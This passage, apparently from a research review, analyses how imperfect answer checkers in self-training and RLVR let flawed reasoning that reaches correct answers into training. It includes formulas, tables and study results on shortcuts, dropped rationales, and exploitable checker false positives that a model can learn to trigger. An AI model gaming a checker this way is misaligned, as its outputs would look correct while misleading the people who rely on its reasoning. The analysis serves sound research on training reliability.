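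On solutions labelled by experts with PhDs, the judge that Ren and colleagues used found 61% of the shortcuts, but the experts considered about a third of the solutions it flagged to be clean. These false alarms offset most of the misses, so the judge flagged 32.4% of the solutions and the experts flagged 35.2%. The paper nevertheless presents its rates as lower bounds because the judge misses shortcuts. The experts' figure is not an estimate of how common shortcuts are, because the researchers deliberately included many solutions that an earlier version of the judge had flagged.

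Models can also miss flawed reasoning when the final answer is correct. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* tested Gemini 3 Flash on PRM800K, a set of mathematics solutions in which people have labelled the errors. The model detected 93.5% of flawed solutions when the final answer was wrong and 83% when it was right.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) had models grade solutions with valid answers but invalid reasoning from 0 to 3. OpenAI's o1 gave full marks to 74.8% of them, GPT-5 to 48.4% and Claude Fable 5 to 16.6%. Estimates of how often correct answers come with flawed rationales therefore depend on the grading model. A judge like o1 would miss most of the flawed rationales, while the Gemini judge in Mang and colleagues' study would report twice as many on MATH-500 as people did.

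## How checker errors enter the training set

The amount of flawed reasoning in the training set depends on how often the model reasons soundly and how often the checker accepts each kind of solution. Let s be the share of the model's solutions to a question that reason soundly. Let a be the probability that the checker accepts a sound solution, and g the probability that it accepts an unsound one. Of all the solutions, a fraction sa are sound and pass, and a fraction (1 − s)g are unsound and pass, so

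flawed share of accepted solutions = (1 − s)g / (sa + (1 − s)g).

An unsound solution can pass by reaching the right answer through luck or by giving a wrong answer that the checker accepts. The probability g includes both cases.

### Why hard questions contribute the worst data

Suppose the checker and the reference answers are perfect and every sound solution ends in the right answer, so a = 1. If unsound solutions reach the right answer only as often as random guesses, g is 0.5 for a question with two options and 0.2 for one with five. The table uses an assumed value of 0.01 for an open question with a numeric answer.

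| Type of question | s = 0.01 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options (g = 0.5) | 98% | 82% | 33% | 5% |
| Five options (g = 0.2) | 95% | 64% | 17% | 2% |
| Open numeric answer (g = 0.01) | 50% | 8% | 1% | 0.1% |

When 10% of the model's solutions use sound reasoning, most of the accepted solutions to multiple-choice questions are flawed, compared with 8% of those to open questions. When only 1% do, half of the accepted solutions to open questions are flawed. This fits the higher rates of flawed reasoning that Wang and colleagues found on harder test sets.

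Checker errors change a and g. If the checker accepts 2% of wrong answers, g for the open question rises from 0.01 to about 0.03, and the flawed share at s = 0.1 rises from 8% to 21%. A wrong reference answer reduces a to zero, so every accepted solution is flawed. False negatives need not change the flawed share. If a checker rejects a fifth of right answers regardless of the reasoning behind them, a and the part of g that comes from lucky right answers both fall by a fifth, which only makes the training set smaller.

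The value of g also varies between questions of the same type. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) examined the wrong answers that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave to mathematics problems. The more often the model failed a problem, the more varied its wrong answers tended to be (correlation 0.55). If answers are more varied, an unsound solution is less likely to reach the right one, which may partly offset the effect of difficulty. But on some problems the model failed often and gave nearly the same wrong answer each time. If the reference answer contains that mistake, g is close to 1.

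### More attempts and higher temperatures

Developers often let a model try a hard question many times. If the model makes k attempts, all unsound, and each has probability g of passing the checker, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − g)ᵏ. With g = 0.01, this is 1% for one attempt, 47% for 64 and 63% for 100. Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives harder problems more attempts, for example 2, then 10, then 100.

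More attempts raise the share of flawed solutions when the developer also limits how many solutions each question can contribute. Without that limit, more attempts multiply sound and flawed solutions equally, so the share stays the same. Suppose a model always solves 500 questions soundly and never solves another 500, for which g = 0.01.

| Procedure | Sound solutions kept | Flawed solutions kept | Flawed share |
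|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt per question | 500 | 5 | 1% |
| 64 attempts, all accepted solutions kept | 32,000 | 320 | 1% |
| 64 attempts, at most 10 kept per question | 5,000 | 320 | 6% |
| 64 attempts, at most 1 kept per question | 500 | 237 | 32% |

Singh and colleagues kept at most 10 solutions per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training set. The drawback, as the table shows, is that such a limit discards surplus sound solutions to easy problems but keeps nearly all the solutions to hard problems that reach the right answer by luck.

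Koh and colleagues found a similar drawback when they changed which questions the model tried. One version of their method favoured questions that the model had not tried recently and, among those, the ones it had found hardest. When GPT-4o judged samples of 100 accepted solutions, flawed reasoning was on average 9% more common across four datasets than with ordinary sampling. Their full method therefore returns to easier questions more often while the model is weak.

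A developer can also favour questions on which several attempts agree. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for agents in the physical world, draws four solutions per question and treats agreement between their answers as a sign that the model was not guessing. If a developer requires at least two of the four solutions to be correct, instead of one, the chance that an unsolvable question with g = 0.01 passes falls from 4% to 0.06%. But the chance for a question that the model solves soundly 10% of the time also falls, from 37% to 6%. The rule removes most of the lucky guesses, but also most of the hard questions that the model can sometimes solve. It gives little protection when questions have only two options, because pure guessing passes 69% of the time.

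Zelikman and colleagues tried drawing more samples at temperatures such as 0.5 and 0.7 instead of using rationalization. These temperatures made right answers with wrong reasoning much more likely, and the resulting models were consistently worse than those from the basic loop without rationalization. In arithmetic, the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

At a higher temperature, more steps go wrong and s falls, while extra attempts give the model more chances to reach the right answer by luck. The experiment changed temperature and the number of attempts together, so it does not show which did more harm. Singh and colleagues also sampled at 0.7, but their models improved. They used PaLM 2, which is far more capable than GPT-J and probably reasoned soundly often enough to improve despite the extra randomness.

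### What false negatives leave out

A checker that rejects some kinds of correct answers more than others changes the mix of the training set as well as its size. Suppose 800 of 1,000 questions have whole numbers as answers and 200 have intervals, and the model solves 60% of each. If the checker accepts 98% of the correct whole numbers but 30% of the correct intervals, the training set will contain 470 whole-number solutions and 36 interval solutions. The share of intervals falls from 20% of the questions to 7% of the training set.

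A model can adapt to some of these errors by changing its notation, just as some models learned to box their answers. But if the checker rejects every form of the correct answer, for instance because its parser cannot read sets, questions with such answers disappear from the training set.

Self-training can severely reduce a model's accuracy on a question format, as Kadlčík and Štefánik (2024) found in *Self-training Language Models for Arithmetic Reasoning*. The cause there was the choice of training questions, not the checker. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on its own accepted solutions to problems from Ape210K, a collection of over 200,000 mathematics problems, and generated new solutions throughout training. Accuracy on Ape210K's test questions rose from 26.3% to 41.2%. On AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice questions, it fell from 37.8% to 7.9% because the model had lost the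 ability to use the multiple-choice format.

Training on solutions generated once, before training began, left the AQuA-RAT score at 37.8%. Three methods that learn from pairs of accepted and rejected solutions also preserved the format when they used new solutions throughout training, and scored 35.8% to 39.8%. A model therefore seems especially likely to lose whatever the accepted solutions lack when it is continually retrained on them alone.

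In STaR, a false negative also sends the question to rationalization, as if the model had failed to solve it. A rationale that the model writes after being given the correct answer can then replace a sound one that it found by itself.

### Why rationalization adds a separate risk

In rationalization, g is close to 1 because the model can copy the hint. The model has also just failed these questions, so sound reasoning is likely to be rare. Suppose that, with the hint, the model finds a sound derivation 40% of the time and copies the answer in 95% of its other attempts. Then 59% of the rationales that pass the checker are flawed. If the answer were hidden and g were 0.01, the same 40% rate of sound reasoning would give a flawed share of 1.5%.

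A hint could still be worthwhile if it made sound reasoning much more likely. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models problems with and without the correct answer to test whether knowing it improves reasoning. In one test, the models looked for faulty steps in existing solutions, and the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. In the other, the models wrote rationales for 125 problems from each of four datasets, and an automatic metric scored the rationales. With the answer, all four models improved on one dataset, but there was no consistent improvement overall.

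These results suggest that a hint can raise g much more reliably than it raises s. They are only indirect evidence about STaR, because the tests did not focus on questions that the models had failed. The hint clearly helped in some STaR experiments. On CommonsenseQA, rationalization raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5%, so the benefit of covering more questions outweighed the harm from any additional flawed rationales.

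Rationalization supplied about a tenth of the final training set in that experiment, covering 8.5% of the questions, while ordinary generation covered 78.2%. It may have influenced the model more than its share suggests. Zelikman and colleagues point out that greedy decoding produces the solutions the model is most confident in, which provide a weaker training signal than the hinted ones, at least in the first round.

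Zelikman and colleagues note that, even in arithmetic, a mistake in the working is less likely to make the final answer wrong when the model has seen that answer as a hint. The training example omits the hint, so a rationale that depended on it teaches the model to assert a conclusion that neither the question nor the rationale supports.

### How flaws fade or persist over several rounds

The effect of repeated filtering is easiest to follow with odds. Before the first round, the odds of sound to unsound reasoning are s to 1 − s. Filtering multiplies them by a/g. If the trained model then reasons soundly as often as the accepted solutions did, the next round starts from the new odds and multiplies them by a/g again:

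odds after n rounds = s/(1 − s) × (a/g)ⁿ.

Singh and colleagues' derivation of ReST-EM supports this rule for a single round. Filtering weights each solution by its reward times its probability under the current model, and ideal training would reproduce the resulting distribution. In reinforcement learning, the difference between a and g plays a similar role to the ratio here.

The next table starts from s = 0.1 and a = 1, and gives the share of the model's solutions that reason soundly.

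| Rounds of training | g = 0.5 | g = 0.2 | g = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 36% | 92% |
| 2 | 31% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 47% | 93% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Flawed reasoning becomes less common whenever a is greater than g, though slowly if the answer is easy to guess. It becomes more common if a is less than g, which can happen when the reference answer is wrong.

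However, g is an average over different kinds of unsound reasoning, and filtering does not remove a shortcut that always gives the right answer. Suppose a model reasons soundly in 10% of its solutions, uses such a shortcut in another 10%, and guesses among five options in the rest. After three rounds, guessing falls from 80% to 3% of solutions, but the shortcut rises to 48%, the same share as sound reasoning, because the checker cannot distinguish the two.

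False negatives can even favour the shortcut. If the checker rejects 10% of sound solutions, perhaps because they give the answer in a less common notation, but rejects no shortcut solutions, the ratio of sound to shortcut solutions falls by 10% each round. If the two start out equally common, sound solutions make up only about 26% of the combined total after ten rounds.

A model that can already produce the right answer without a rationale can take a shortcut by leaving it out. In the experiment by Kadlčík and Štefánik, the model trained continually on accepted solutions learned to omit part or all of the rationale in most of its solutions, even as its accuracy on Ape210K rose.

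The odds rule also implies that extra samples in the first round cannot replace a second round, because only a new round multiplies the odds again. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on MATH. One round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3% accuracy, compared with 41.0% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. The differences are small and could have other causes, but they are in the expected direction.

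A checker's bias can also outweigh the benefit of filtering in settings as simple as linear regression. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), retraining on synthetic data filtered by a verifier gave a better estimate than the original data alone when the verifier's bias was small, but a worse one when the bias was large.

### The RL-STaR theorem

*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proves that flawed rationales fade in an idealised version of STaR. Each rationale has N steps, and each step has M possible outcomes, one of them correct. The model chooses the correct outcome with probability (1 + (M − 1)δ)/M and each wrong one with probability (1 − δ)/M. When δ = 0, it guesses at random, and as δ approaches 1, its chance of choosing correctly approaches 1. A rationale with a wrong step can still end in the right answer if a later wrong step happens to lead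 back to it.

According to the theorem, δ rises towards 1 at every step if the model starts better than chance at all steps, or at all but one. The probability that an accepted rationale contains a wrong step then falls towards zero. If two or more steps start at chance, the model does not improve. Zelikman and colleagues likewise report that STaR needs a model that starts above chance, and that GPT-2 was too weak to begin improving even at arithmetic.

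One of the paper's experiments has three steps, 64 possible outcomes and a starting δ of 0.1, so the model gets each step right about 11% of the time. The paper's formulas imply that 91% of the rationales accepted in the first round contain a wrong step. The share falls to 73% in the second round, 18% in the third and about 0.1% in the fourth.

Unlike in the simple odds calculation, g changes from round to round. An unsound rationale passes only if one mistake cancels another, which becomes rarer as the model makes fewer mistakes. In this example, g falls from 1.5% in the first round to 0.2% in the fourth. The model also learns individual steps instead of whole rationales, so it can combine a correct step from one accepted rationale with a wrong step from another. This makes the early rounds slower than the odds rule predicts.

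The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Each step depends only on the step before it, not on the question or on earlier steps.
- Training reproduces the frequencies of steps in the accepted set exactly.
- At any given step, the model is equally accurate on every question, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong outcomes.
- The numbers of steps and of possible outcomes are fixed.
- The loop does not use rationalization, and the reward is always correct.

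The even spread of errors rules out a shortcut that reliably leads to the right answer. Chang and colleagues show with a counterexample that the first assumption matters just as much. In their two-step problem, the model can see the original question when it writes the second step. After one round, it has learned which second step makes up for a wrong first step. Every flawed rationale of this kind now ends in the right answer, so the training set, including these flawed rationales, stays the same in all later rounds.

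Language models normally have the question in their input at every step, but Chang and colleagues argue that they rely mostly on the last few steps, which makes the assumption approximately true. This is plausible for long addition, where each line follows from the one before, but less so for the miracle steps that Mang and colleagues described, in which a model writes the right answer after working that does not lead to it.

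In experiments with three small models, including GPT-2, the share of flawed rationales in the training set fell from round to round, as the theorem predicts. But the researchers had built most of the theorem's assumptions into the models. They let each model see only the previous step, retrained it from scratch on examples with the required pattern of errors, and restricted its output to valid outcomes. Two other experiments allowed uneven accuracy and a varying number of outcomes, but no experiment let a model see the whole rationale. The results are therefore better evidence for the mathematics than for its application to ordinary language models.

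The models also improved faster than predicted because they gave extra probability to the most common steps in the accepted set. Lowering the sampling temperature sped up learning too, and raising it slowed learning down. Favoring common steps helped in the experiments, where the most common step was the correct one. If a flawed step were the most common, the same tendency would presumably reinforce it.

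### Memorized solutions, restarts and uneven practice

The odds calculation assumes that unsound reasoning must reach the correct answer by luck again in every round. That holds if the model learns a general habit, such as guessing, and applies it to new questions. But if the model sees the same questions again, it may memorize a lucky solution. The checker will then accept that solution every time, so later rounds cannot remove it. Some overfitting of this kind may have occurred in Singh and colleagues' experiments. Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily over the rounds, but test accuracy in mathematics improved little after the first round, and test accuracy in programming fell in the second.

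The trained model also imitates the accepted solutions imperfectly, which matters most when each round restarts from the base model. Suppose the trained model reasons like the accepted solutions half of the time and like the model it was trained from the other half. Suppose also that 10% of solutions are sound at the start (s = 0.1), and that all sound solutions (a = 1) and 20% of flawed ones (g = 0.2) are accepted. If every round restarts from the base model, the share of the model's solutions that are sound levels off at about 45%, and about 20% of the accepted set stays flawed no matter how many rounds follow. If each round continues from the latest model, the flawed share keeps shrinking.

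Koh and colleagues found that continuing from the latest model raised average accuracy from 73.6% to 79.0%. This is consistent with the calculation, although continued training could also help for reasons unrelated to flawed rationales. But when a shortcut always passes the checker, continuing removes the restart that would pull the model back towards its original mix of reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues describe a milder way to limit such changes. They found that keeping the worked examples in the prompt made rationales much less likely to drift from the style of the originals.

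Finally, the calculation ignores the fact that the model practises easy questions more than hard ones. Koh and colleagues found that this imbalance persists. They divided questions into quarters by how often the model had trained on them, and three rounds later 72.4% of the least-trained quarter and 91.2% of the most-trained quarter were still in the same quarter. Hard questions, which produce the highest share of flawed rationales, therefore tend to remain the least practised.

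## What flawed rationales do to the model trained on them

Researchers disagree about how much harm it does to train a model on rationales that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning, partly because they measure different outcomes. The model might give fewer right answers, reason less validly, or lose calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. If it learns to write 9 × 5 = 50 and then answer 45, its reasoning gets worse but its answers stay correct, so measuring only final answers would not reveal the harm.

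### Right answers after irrelevant or wrong working

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested rationales that had nothing to do with the question. The task was to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Each rationale was the record of a run of A*, a standard search algorithm, listing each cell it considered, the length of the path to it and the estimated distance left. A* follows exact rules, so a program can check every step of the record.

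The first model had 380 million parameters and was trained from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with the record of an A* search and a correct path. For the second model, the records were shuffled, so that each maze kept its correct path but had another maze's record. The table gives results for two kinds of training maze. Its last column gives results on cave-like mazes, which neither training set contained.

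| Training mazes | Records in training | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths with a valid record | Correct paths, cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | – | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Matching | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Shuffled | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Matching | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Shuffled | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

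Shuffled records worked at least as well as matching ones here, and on loop-free mazes they worked far better than no records. Matching records are hard to write, which may explain part of the advantage shuffled records had over them. The model trained on matching records from random-wall mazes produced malformed records 31% of the time, compared with 4% for its counterpart trained on shuffled records. A mistake in a matching record can also mislead the model about the path.

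A checker normally accepts a mix of sound and flawed rationales, and training on a mix did worse in this experiment. In a smaller version with 50,000 mazes, accuracy fell when Valmeekam and colleagues shuffled only some of the records, and recovered as the shuffled share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning.

Irrelevant rationales did less well with a pretrained model, which is what STaR starts from. Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 50,000 loop-free mazes, did worse with shuffled records than with matching ones on all five kinds of test maze, and worse than with no records on four of them. On one kind, it solved 99.3% with matching records, 76.6% with shuffled ones and 78.2% with none. The paper describes these results as largely consistent with the earlier ones, but they show almost no benefit from adding irrelevant rationales to the paths.

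*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) built training examples that pair flawed rationales with correct answers to questions about short texts. One question asks where a man also worked while he was employed at Haigazian University. The correct rationale names the relation between the two jobs ("during") and quotes the sentence that contains the answer. The flawed rationale names a different relation and quotes an irrelevant sentence.

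The table gives answer accuracy after fine-tuning. CoTemp QA contains questions about overlapping events, MARCO contains real search queries, and bAbI contains simple reasoning puzzles.

| Dataset | Model | No rationales | Correct rationales | Wrong rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
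| MARCO | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| bAbI | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

Training on wrong rationales gave higher accuracy than training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons and lower accuracy in four, including the only one with a larger model. In five of the seven, correct rationales gave lower accuracy than using no rationales. Most of these questions apparently don't need written working, so the results are weak evidence about arithmetic, where a model usually needs the intermediate steps.

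Bhambri and colleagues also scored the reasoning. On CoTemp QA, Qwen3-1.7B named the right relation 47.1% of the time after training on correct rationales and 20.4% after training on wrong ones. Its reasoning was less valid after training on wrong rationales, even though its answers were more accurate. The scores for quoting the right sentence are harder to trust. On MARCO, the same model scored 52.5% after training on wrong rationales and 40.6% after training on correct ones, although the wrong rationales were supposed to quote the wrong text.

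### Useful steps in solutions with wrong answers

*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption behind answer filtering by training smaller models on solutions that a checker would reject. A 27-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote the solutions. The next table gives Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on four tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and MBPP consists of short programming problems.

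| Training solutions | MATH-500 | GSM8K | Countdown | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 17% | 29% | – | 22% |
| Written by the larger model, right answer | 23% | 38% | 36% | 29% |
| Written by the larger model, wrong answer | 19% | 40% | 16% | 26% |

Training on solutions with wrong answers gave better results than training on human-written ones on all three tasks that had both. But the two sets also differ in style, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correctness. When the larger model paraphrased the human solutions, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 17% to 20%. Chandra and colleagues argue that a model learns more easily from text that resembles its own.

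Comparing right and wrong answers from the same larger model largely removes the difference in style. In that comparison, training on solutions with right answers gave better results on three of the four tasks, by 20 points on Countdown. On GSM8K, training on solutions with wrong answers did better by two points, but each set had only 594 solutions, and the two sets may not have covered the same questions.

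Chandra and colleagues read a few of the training solutions but did not score the trained models' reasoning. Among solutions by the larger Gemma model, four of ten with right answers were fundamentally flawed, and six of ten with wrong answers had only minor problems. On a question about how many four-course programmes include English and at least one of two mathematics courses, the model described overlapping cases, counted three programmes in each, and reached the correct total of nine by luck.

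They then had the larger model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with its solutions that reached the right answer. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 23% with no flawed solutions in the set to 18% when a quarter were flawed, 14% at half, 12% at three-quarters and 8% when all were flawed. Without fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B scored 12%. The flawed solutions also had wrong answers, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the flawed reasoning.

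An answer filter can still help. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on solutions written by a 0.5-billion-parameter model. Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.2% to 52.0% when they used every solution, but rose to 69.2% when they kept only those with right answers.

### Corrupting GSM8K solutions in 361 ways

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT*, separated the effect of wrong working from that of a wrong answer. (SFT is supervised fine-tuning.) They first collected 601 wrong solutions by OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1 billion parameters, and found six common mistakes:

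- an arithmetic slip
- an invented number
- the wrong operation, such as multiplying instead of dividing
- a number from the problem used in the wrong place
- an unnecessary extra step
- a missing step

A program then inserted one of these mistakes into a human-written GSM8K solution and recalculated the later equations to match. This worked for 6,913 of the 7,473 training solutions. The mistake went into either the first or the last equation, and the corrupted share of the training set ranged from 10% to 100% in steps of ten points. Each set used one of three combinations: wrong working with a wrong answer, wrong working with the right answer, or right working with a wrong answer. The six kinds of mistake, two positions, ten shares and three combinations give 360 corrupted training sets, and the uncorrupted set brings the total to 361.

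After fine-tuning on the uncorrupted set, OLMo-2-1B solved 43.61% of the test questions in at least one of two attempts. Average accuracy fell steadily as more of the solutions were corrupted, reaching 13.80% when all of them were. Mistakes in the first equation did more damage than mistakes in the last, and invented numbers did less damage than the other types of mistake.

Training on right working with a wrong answer lowered accuracy most, followed by wrong working with a wrong answer. Wrong working with the right answer lowered it least, so the average drop of 13.80% overstates the harm from these flawed-but-correct rationales. The order also depends on the scoring, which covers only the final answer, so a model that perfectly imitates right working followed by a wrong answer gets no credit for the working.

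Misra and colleagues then trained every fine-tuned model with GRPO on the original questions and correct reference answers. Accuracy returned to about 60% regardless of the corruption. The model fine-tuned on the uncorrupted set reached 60.71%, and the lowest score from a corrupted set was only 1.83 points below that.

However, a model fine-tuned on just eight made-up examples, each stating a false sum such as 655 + 115 = 26, beat that 60.71%, reaching 69.30% after GRPO. GRPO without fine-tuning reached only 35.00%. Misra and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning mainly teaches the form of a solution, while reinforcement learning finds the reasoning. Formatting probably accounts for much of that low score, because the checker required an exact answer format and the model trained without fine-tuning wrote poorly formatted solutions. Given 32 attempts per question, that model solved 80.1%, less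 than ten points below the others.

The experiments cover one small model and one dataset of easy problems. They also depend on clean rewards, since a checker that accepted the corrupted answers would have reinforced them. Misra and colleagues did not score the reasoning, so they showed only that the answers recovered. The recovery also does not apply to STaR, which has no later GRPO stage to repair the damage.

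### The case that answer rewards improve reasoning anyway

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (RLVR for short) that rewarding right answers also makes sound reasoning more common. They were responding to a puzzling pattern in pass@K (success in at least one of K attempts). A model trained with RLVR usually beats its base model when K is 1, but the base model often catches up when K is large. This could mean that RLVR only makes the model more likely to produce solutions the base model could already find.

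Wen and colleagues suggest that many of the base model's late successes are lucky guesses. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct (CoT stands for chain of thought). If a model writes G solutions to a question, c of them with the right answer and d with the right answer and sound reasoning, then

pass@K = 1 − (G − c choose K) / (G choose K),

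CoT-Pass@K = 1 − (G − d choose K) / (G choose K).

For example, suppose two of four solutions have the right answer but only one of those two has sound reasoning. Then pass@2 is 1 − 1/6, or 83%, while CoT-Pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

DAPO-Qwen-32B is Qwen2.5-32B after RLVR on about 17,000 mathematics problems. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up with the trained model on pass@K, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was smaller on MATH-500 and AMC, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva Math. A second pair of models, which started from a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on a stronger model's rationales, showed no clear gap at large K on either AIME set.

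The theoretical argument is close to the odds calculation for filtering. Let s again be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, a the probability that a sound solution earns the reward, and g the probability that an unsound one does. With many solutions per question, and σ as the standard deviation of the rewards, the average GRPO advantages are

sound solutions: (1 − s)(a − g)/σ,

unsound solutions: −s(a − g)/σ.

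If a is greater than g, sound solutions have a positive average advantage and unsound ones have a negative one. Wen and colleagues conclude that the share of sound reasoning rises with every update. They acknowledge that a may not be greater than g when the base model has a bias or false belief that happens to produce right answers.

If 10% of solutions are sound (s = 0.1), all of those reach the right answer (a = 1), and 20% of unsound solutions do too (g = 0.2), the average advantage is +1.60 for sound solutions and −0.18 for unsound ones. But an unsound solution that reaches the right answer also gets +1.60, because the checker gives it the same reward as a sound one. The average for unsound solutions is negative only because it includes those with wrong answers. Training can therefore make flawed rationales that reach the right answer more common, even when a is well above g.

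Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model on rationales from different stages of an RLVR run. Rationales from later stages produced more accurate models, even when the fine-tuning used only rationales in which a grader had found errors. A rationale with an error can evidently still contain much worth learning. However, this test again measured only the accuracy of answers.

The evidence on reasoning depends on that grader, an 8-billion-parameter model called DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It judged each rationale three times, and Wen and colleagues report results for rationales that passed at least once, by majority or every time. Repetition reduces random errors but not systematic ones, such as a preference for the trained model's style. Wen and colleagues also checked some verdicts by hand, mainly in cases where the grader had rejected the rationales behind all of a model's right answers.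 In one, the base model assumed that a rhombus was a square and still reached the correct answer, 480. Checking such cases can confirm that the grader rejects bad reasoning, but not that the rationales it accepts are sound.

### Accuracy can rise while validity falls

The maze experiments don't need a model grader. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their models further with GRPO, with a reward based only on the path. For the model trained on matching records from random-wall mazes, accuracy on that kind of maze rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

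The next table combines the published rates for that model across all five kinds of test maze, with 1,000 mazes of each kind.

| Checkpoint | Correct path, valid record | Correct path, invalid record | Wrong path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 39% | 6% | 55% |
| 70 | 41% | 20% | 39% |
| 140 | 32% | 36% | 32% |

At first, correct paths with valid records became slightly more common, as Wen and colleagues would predict. Later they became less common than before GRPO, while correct paths with invalid records grew sixfold. Yet the theory's condition seems to have been met by a wide margin. The published rates imply that, before GRPO, a valid record led to a correct path about 97% of the time and an invalid one about 10%. These figures come from test mazes, and the theory describes one training question at a time, so they don't strictly refute it. But they suggest that a large gap between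 a and g isn't enough to keep records valid over a whole training run.

The result was different for the model trained on loop-free mazes. Its accuracy on such mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of its correct paths that were valid rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. Answer rewards can therefore leave reasoning intact, but not reliably.

Wen and colleagues also found that after 400 steps of their own training run, nearly every answer to most of the training questions was right, but for the median question the grader accepted only about 70% of the rationales behind those answers. Once every answer to a question is right, GRPO gets no gradient from that question, so further training on it could not remove the remaining flaws. This fits the miracle steps and other flaws that Mang and colleagues found in a model trained only on final answers.

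### Calibration after STaR

A model trained only on accepted solutions never practises recognising a wrong one. *EpiCaR* tests whether this makes the model overconfident. It asks the model after each solution whether the answer is correct, and measures confidence as the probability the model gives to "yes" rather than "no".

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, so 0 is ideal. AUROC is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The table compares six models on MATH before and after STaR.

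| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% → 3.5% | 0.841 → 0.838 | 0.525 → 0.491 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% → 7.4% | 0.376 → 0.382 | 0.555 → 0.562 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% → 13.5% | 0.496 → 0.494 | 0.544 → 0.570 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% → 38.2% | 0.101 → 0.124 | 0.408 → 0.430 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% → 43.2% | 0.093 → 0.273 | 0.676 → 0.765 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% → 49.5% | 0.196 → 0.179 | 0.727 → 0.710 |

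STaR's effect on calibration was mixed, although the paper describes it as consistently harmful. Expected calibration error (ECE) got worse for three models and better for three, mostly by tiny amounts. AUROC improved for four. The only large loss was in Qwen-3-4B, whose ECE nearly tripled, although it also became better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

On GSM8K, the same model's ECE fell from 0.364 to 0.099. A general rise in confidence would explain both changes. The model answers 86% of GSM8K questions correctly but only 43% of MATH questions, so the same extra confidence could be justified on GSM8K and excessive on MATH.

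As a remedy, *EpiCaR* also trains the model on its rejected solutions, as examples of answers it should judge incorrect. For Qwen-3-4B, this gave an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.137 on MATH, about half of STaR's 0.273, with similar accuracy. For Qwen-3-1.7B, ECE was worse than STaR's, at 0.297 compared with 0.124.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of flawed rationales, because every STaR model trained on the mix of sound and flawed rationales that the checker accepted. The remedy also labels solutions by their final answers, so it trains the model to confidently judge a solution correct when the answer is right but the reasoning is flawed.

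## How checker errors change reinforcement learning

RLVR scores new solutions throughout training, so a checker's false-positive rate can rise as the model changes, even if the checker stays the same. If the checker wrongly accepts some kind of answer, training makes that kind of answer more common, and the checker then rewards it more often. This feedback doesn't occur when a filter runs once over a fixed pool of solutions.

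Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random checker errors from systematic ones. When errors are random, the checker is equally likely to reject any right answer, and equally likely to accept any wrong one, whatever the question or solution. The model can't learn to trigger these errors, so the error rates stay constant. A systematic error may have a trigger, such as a keyword, that the model learns to produce or avoid. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the model can learn to trigger it.

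### How random errors weaken the reward

Suppose a checker makes random errors, with a false-positive rate of p and a false-negative rate of n. A right answer then earns 1 − n on average and a wrong answer earns p. The difference between them is

J = 1 − p − n.

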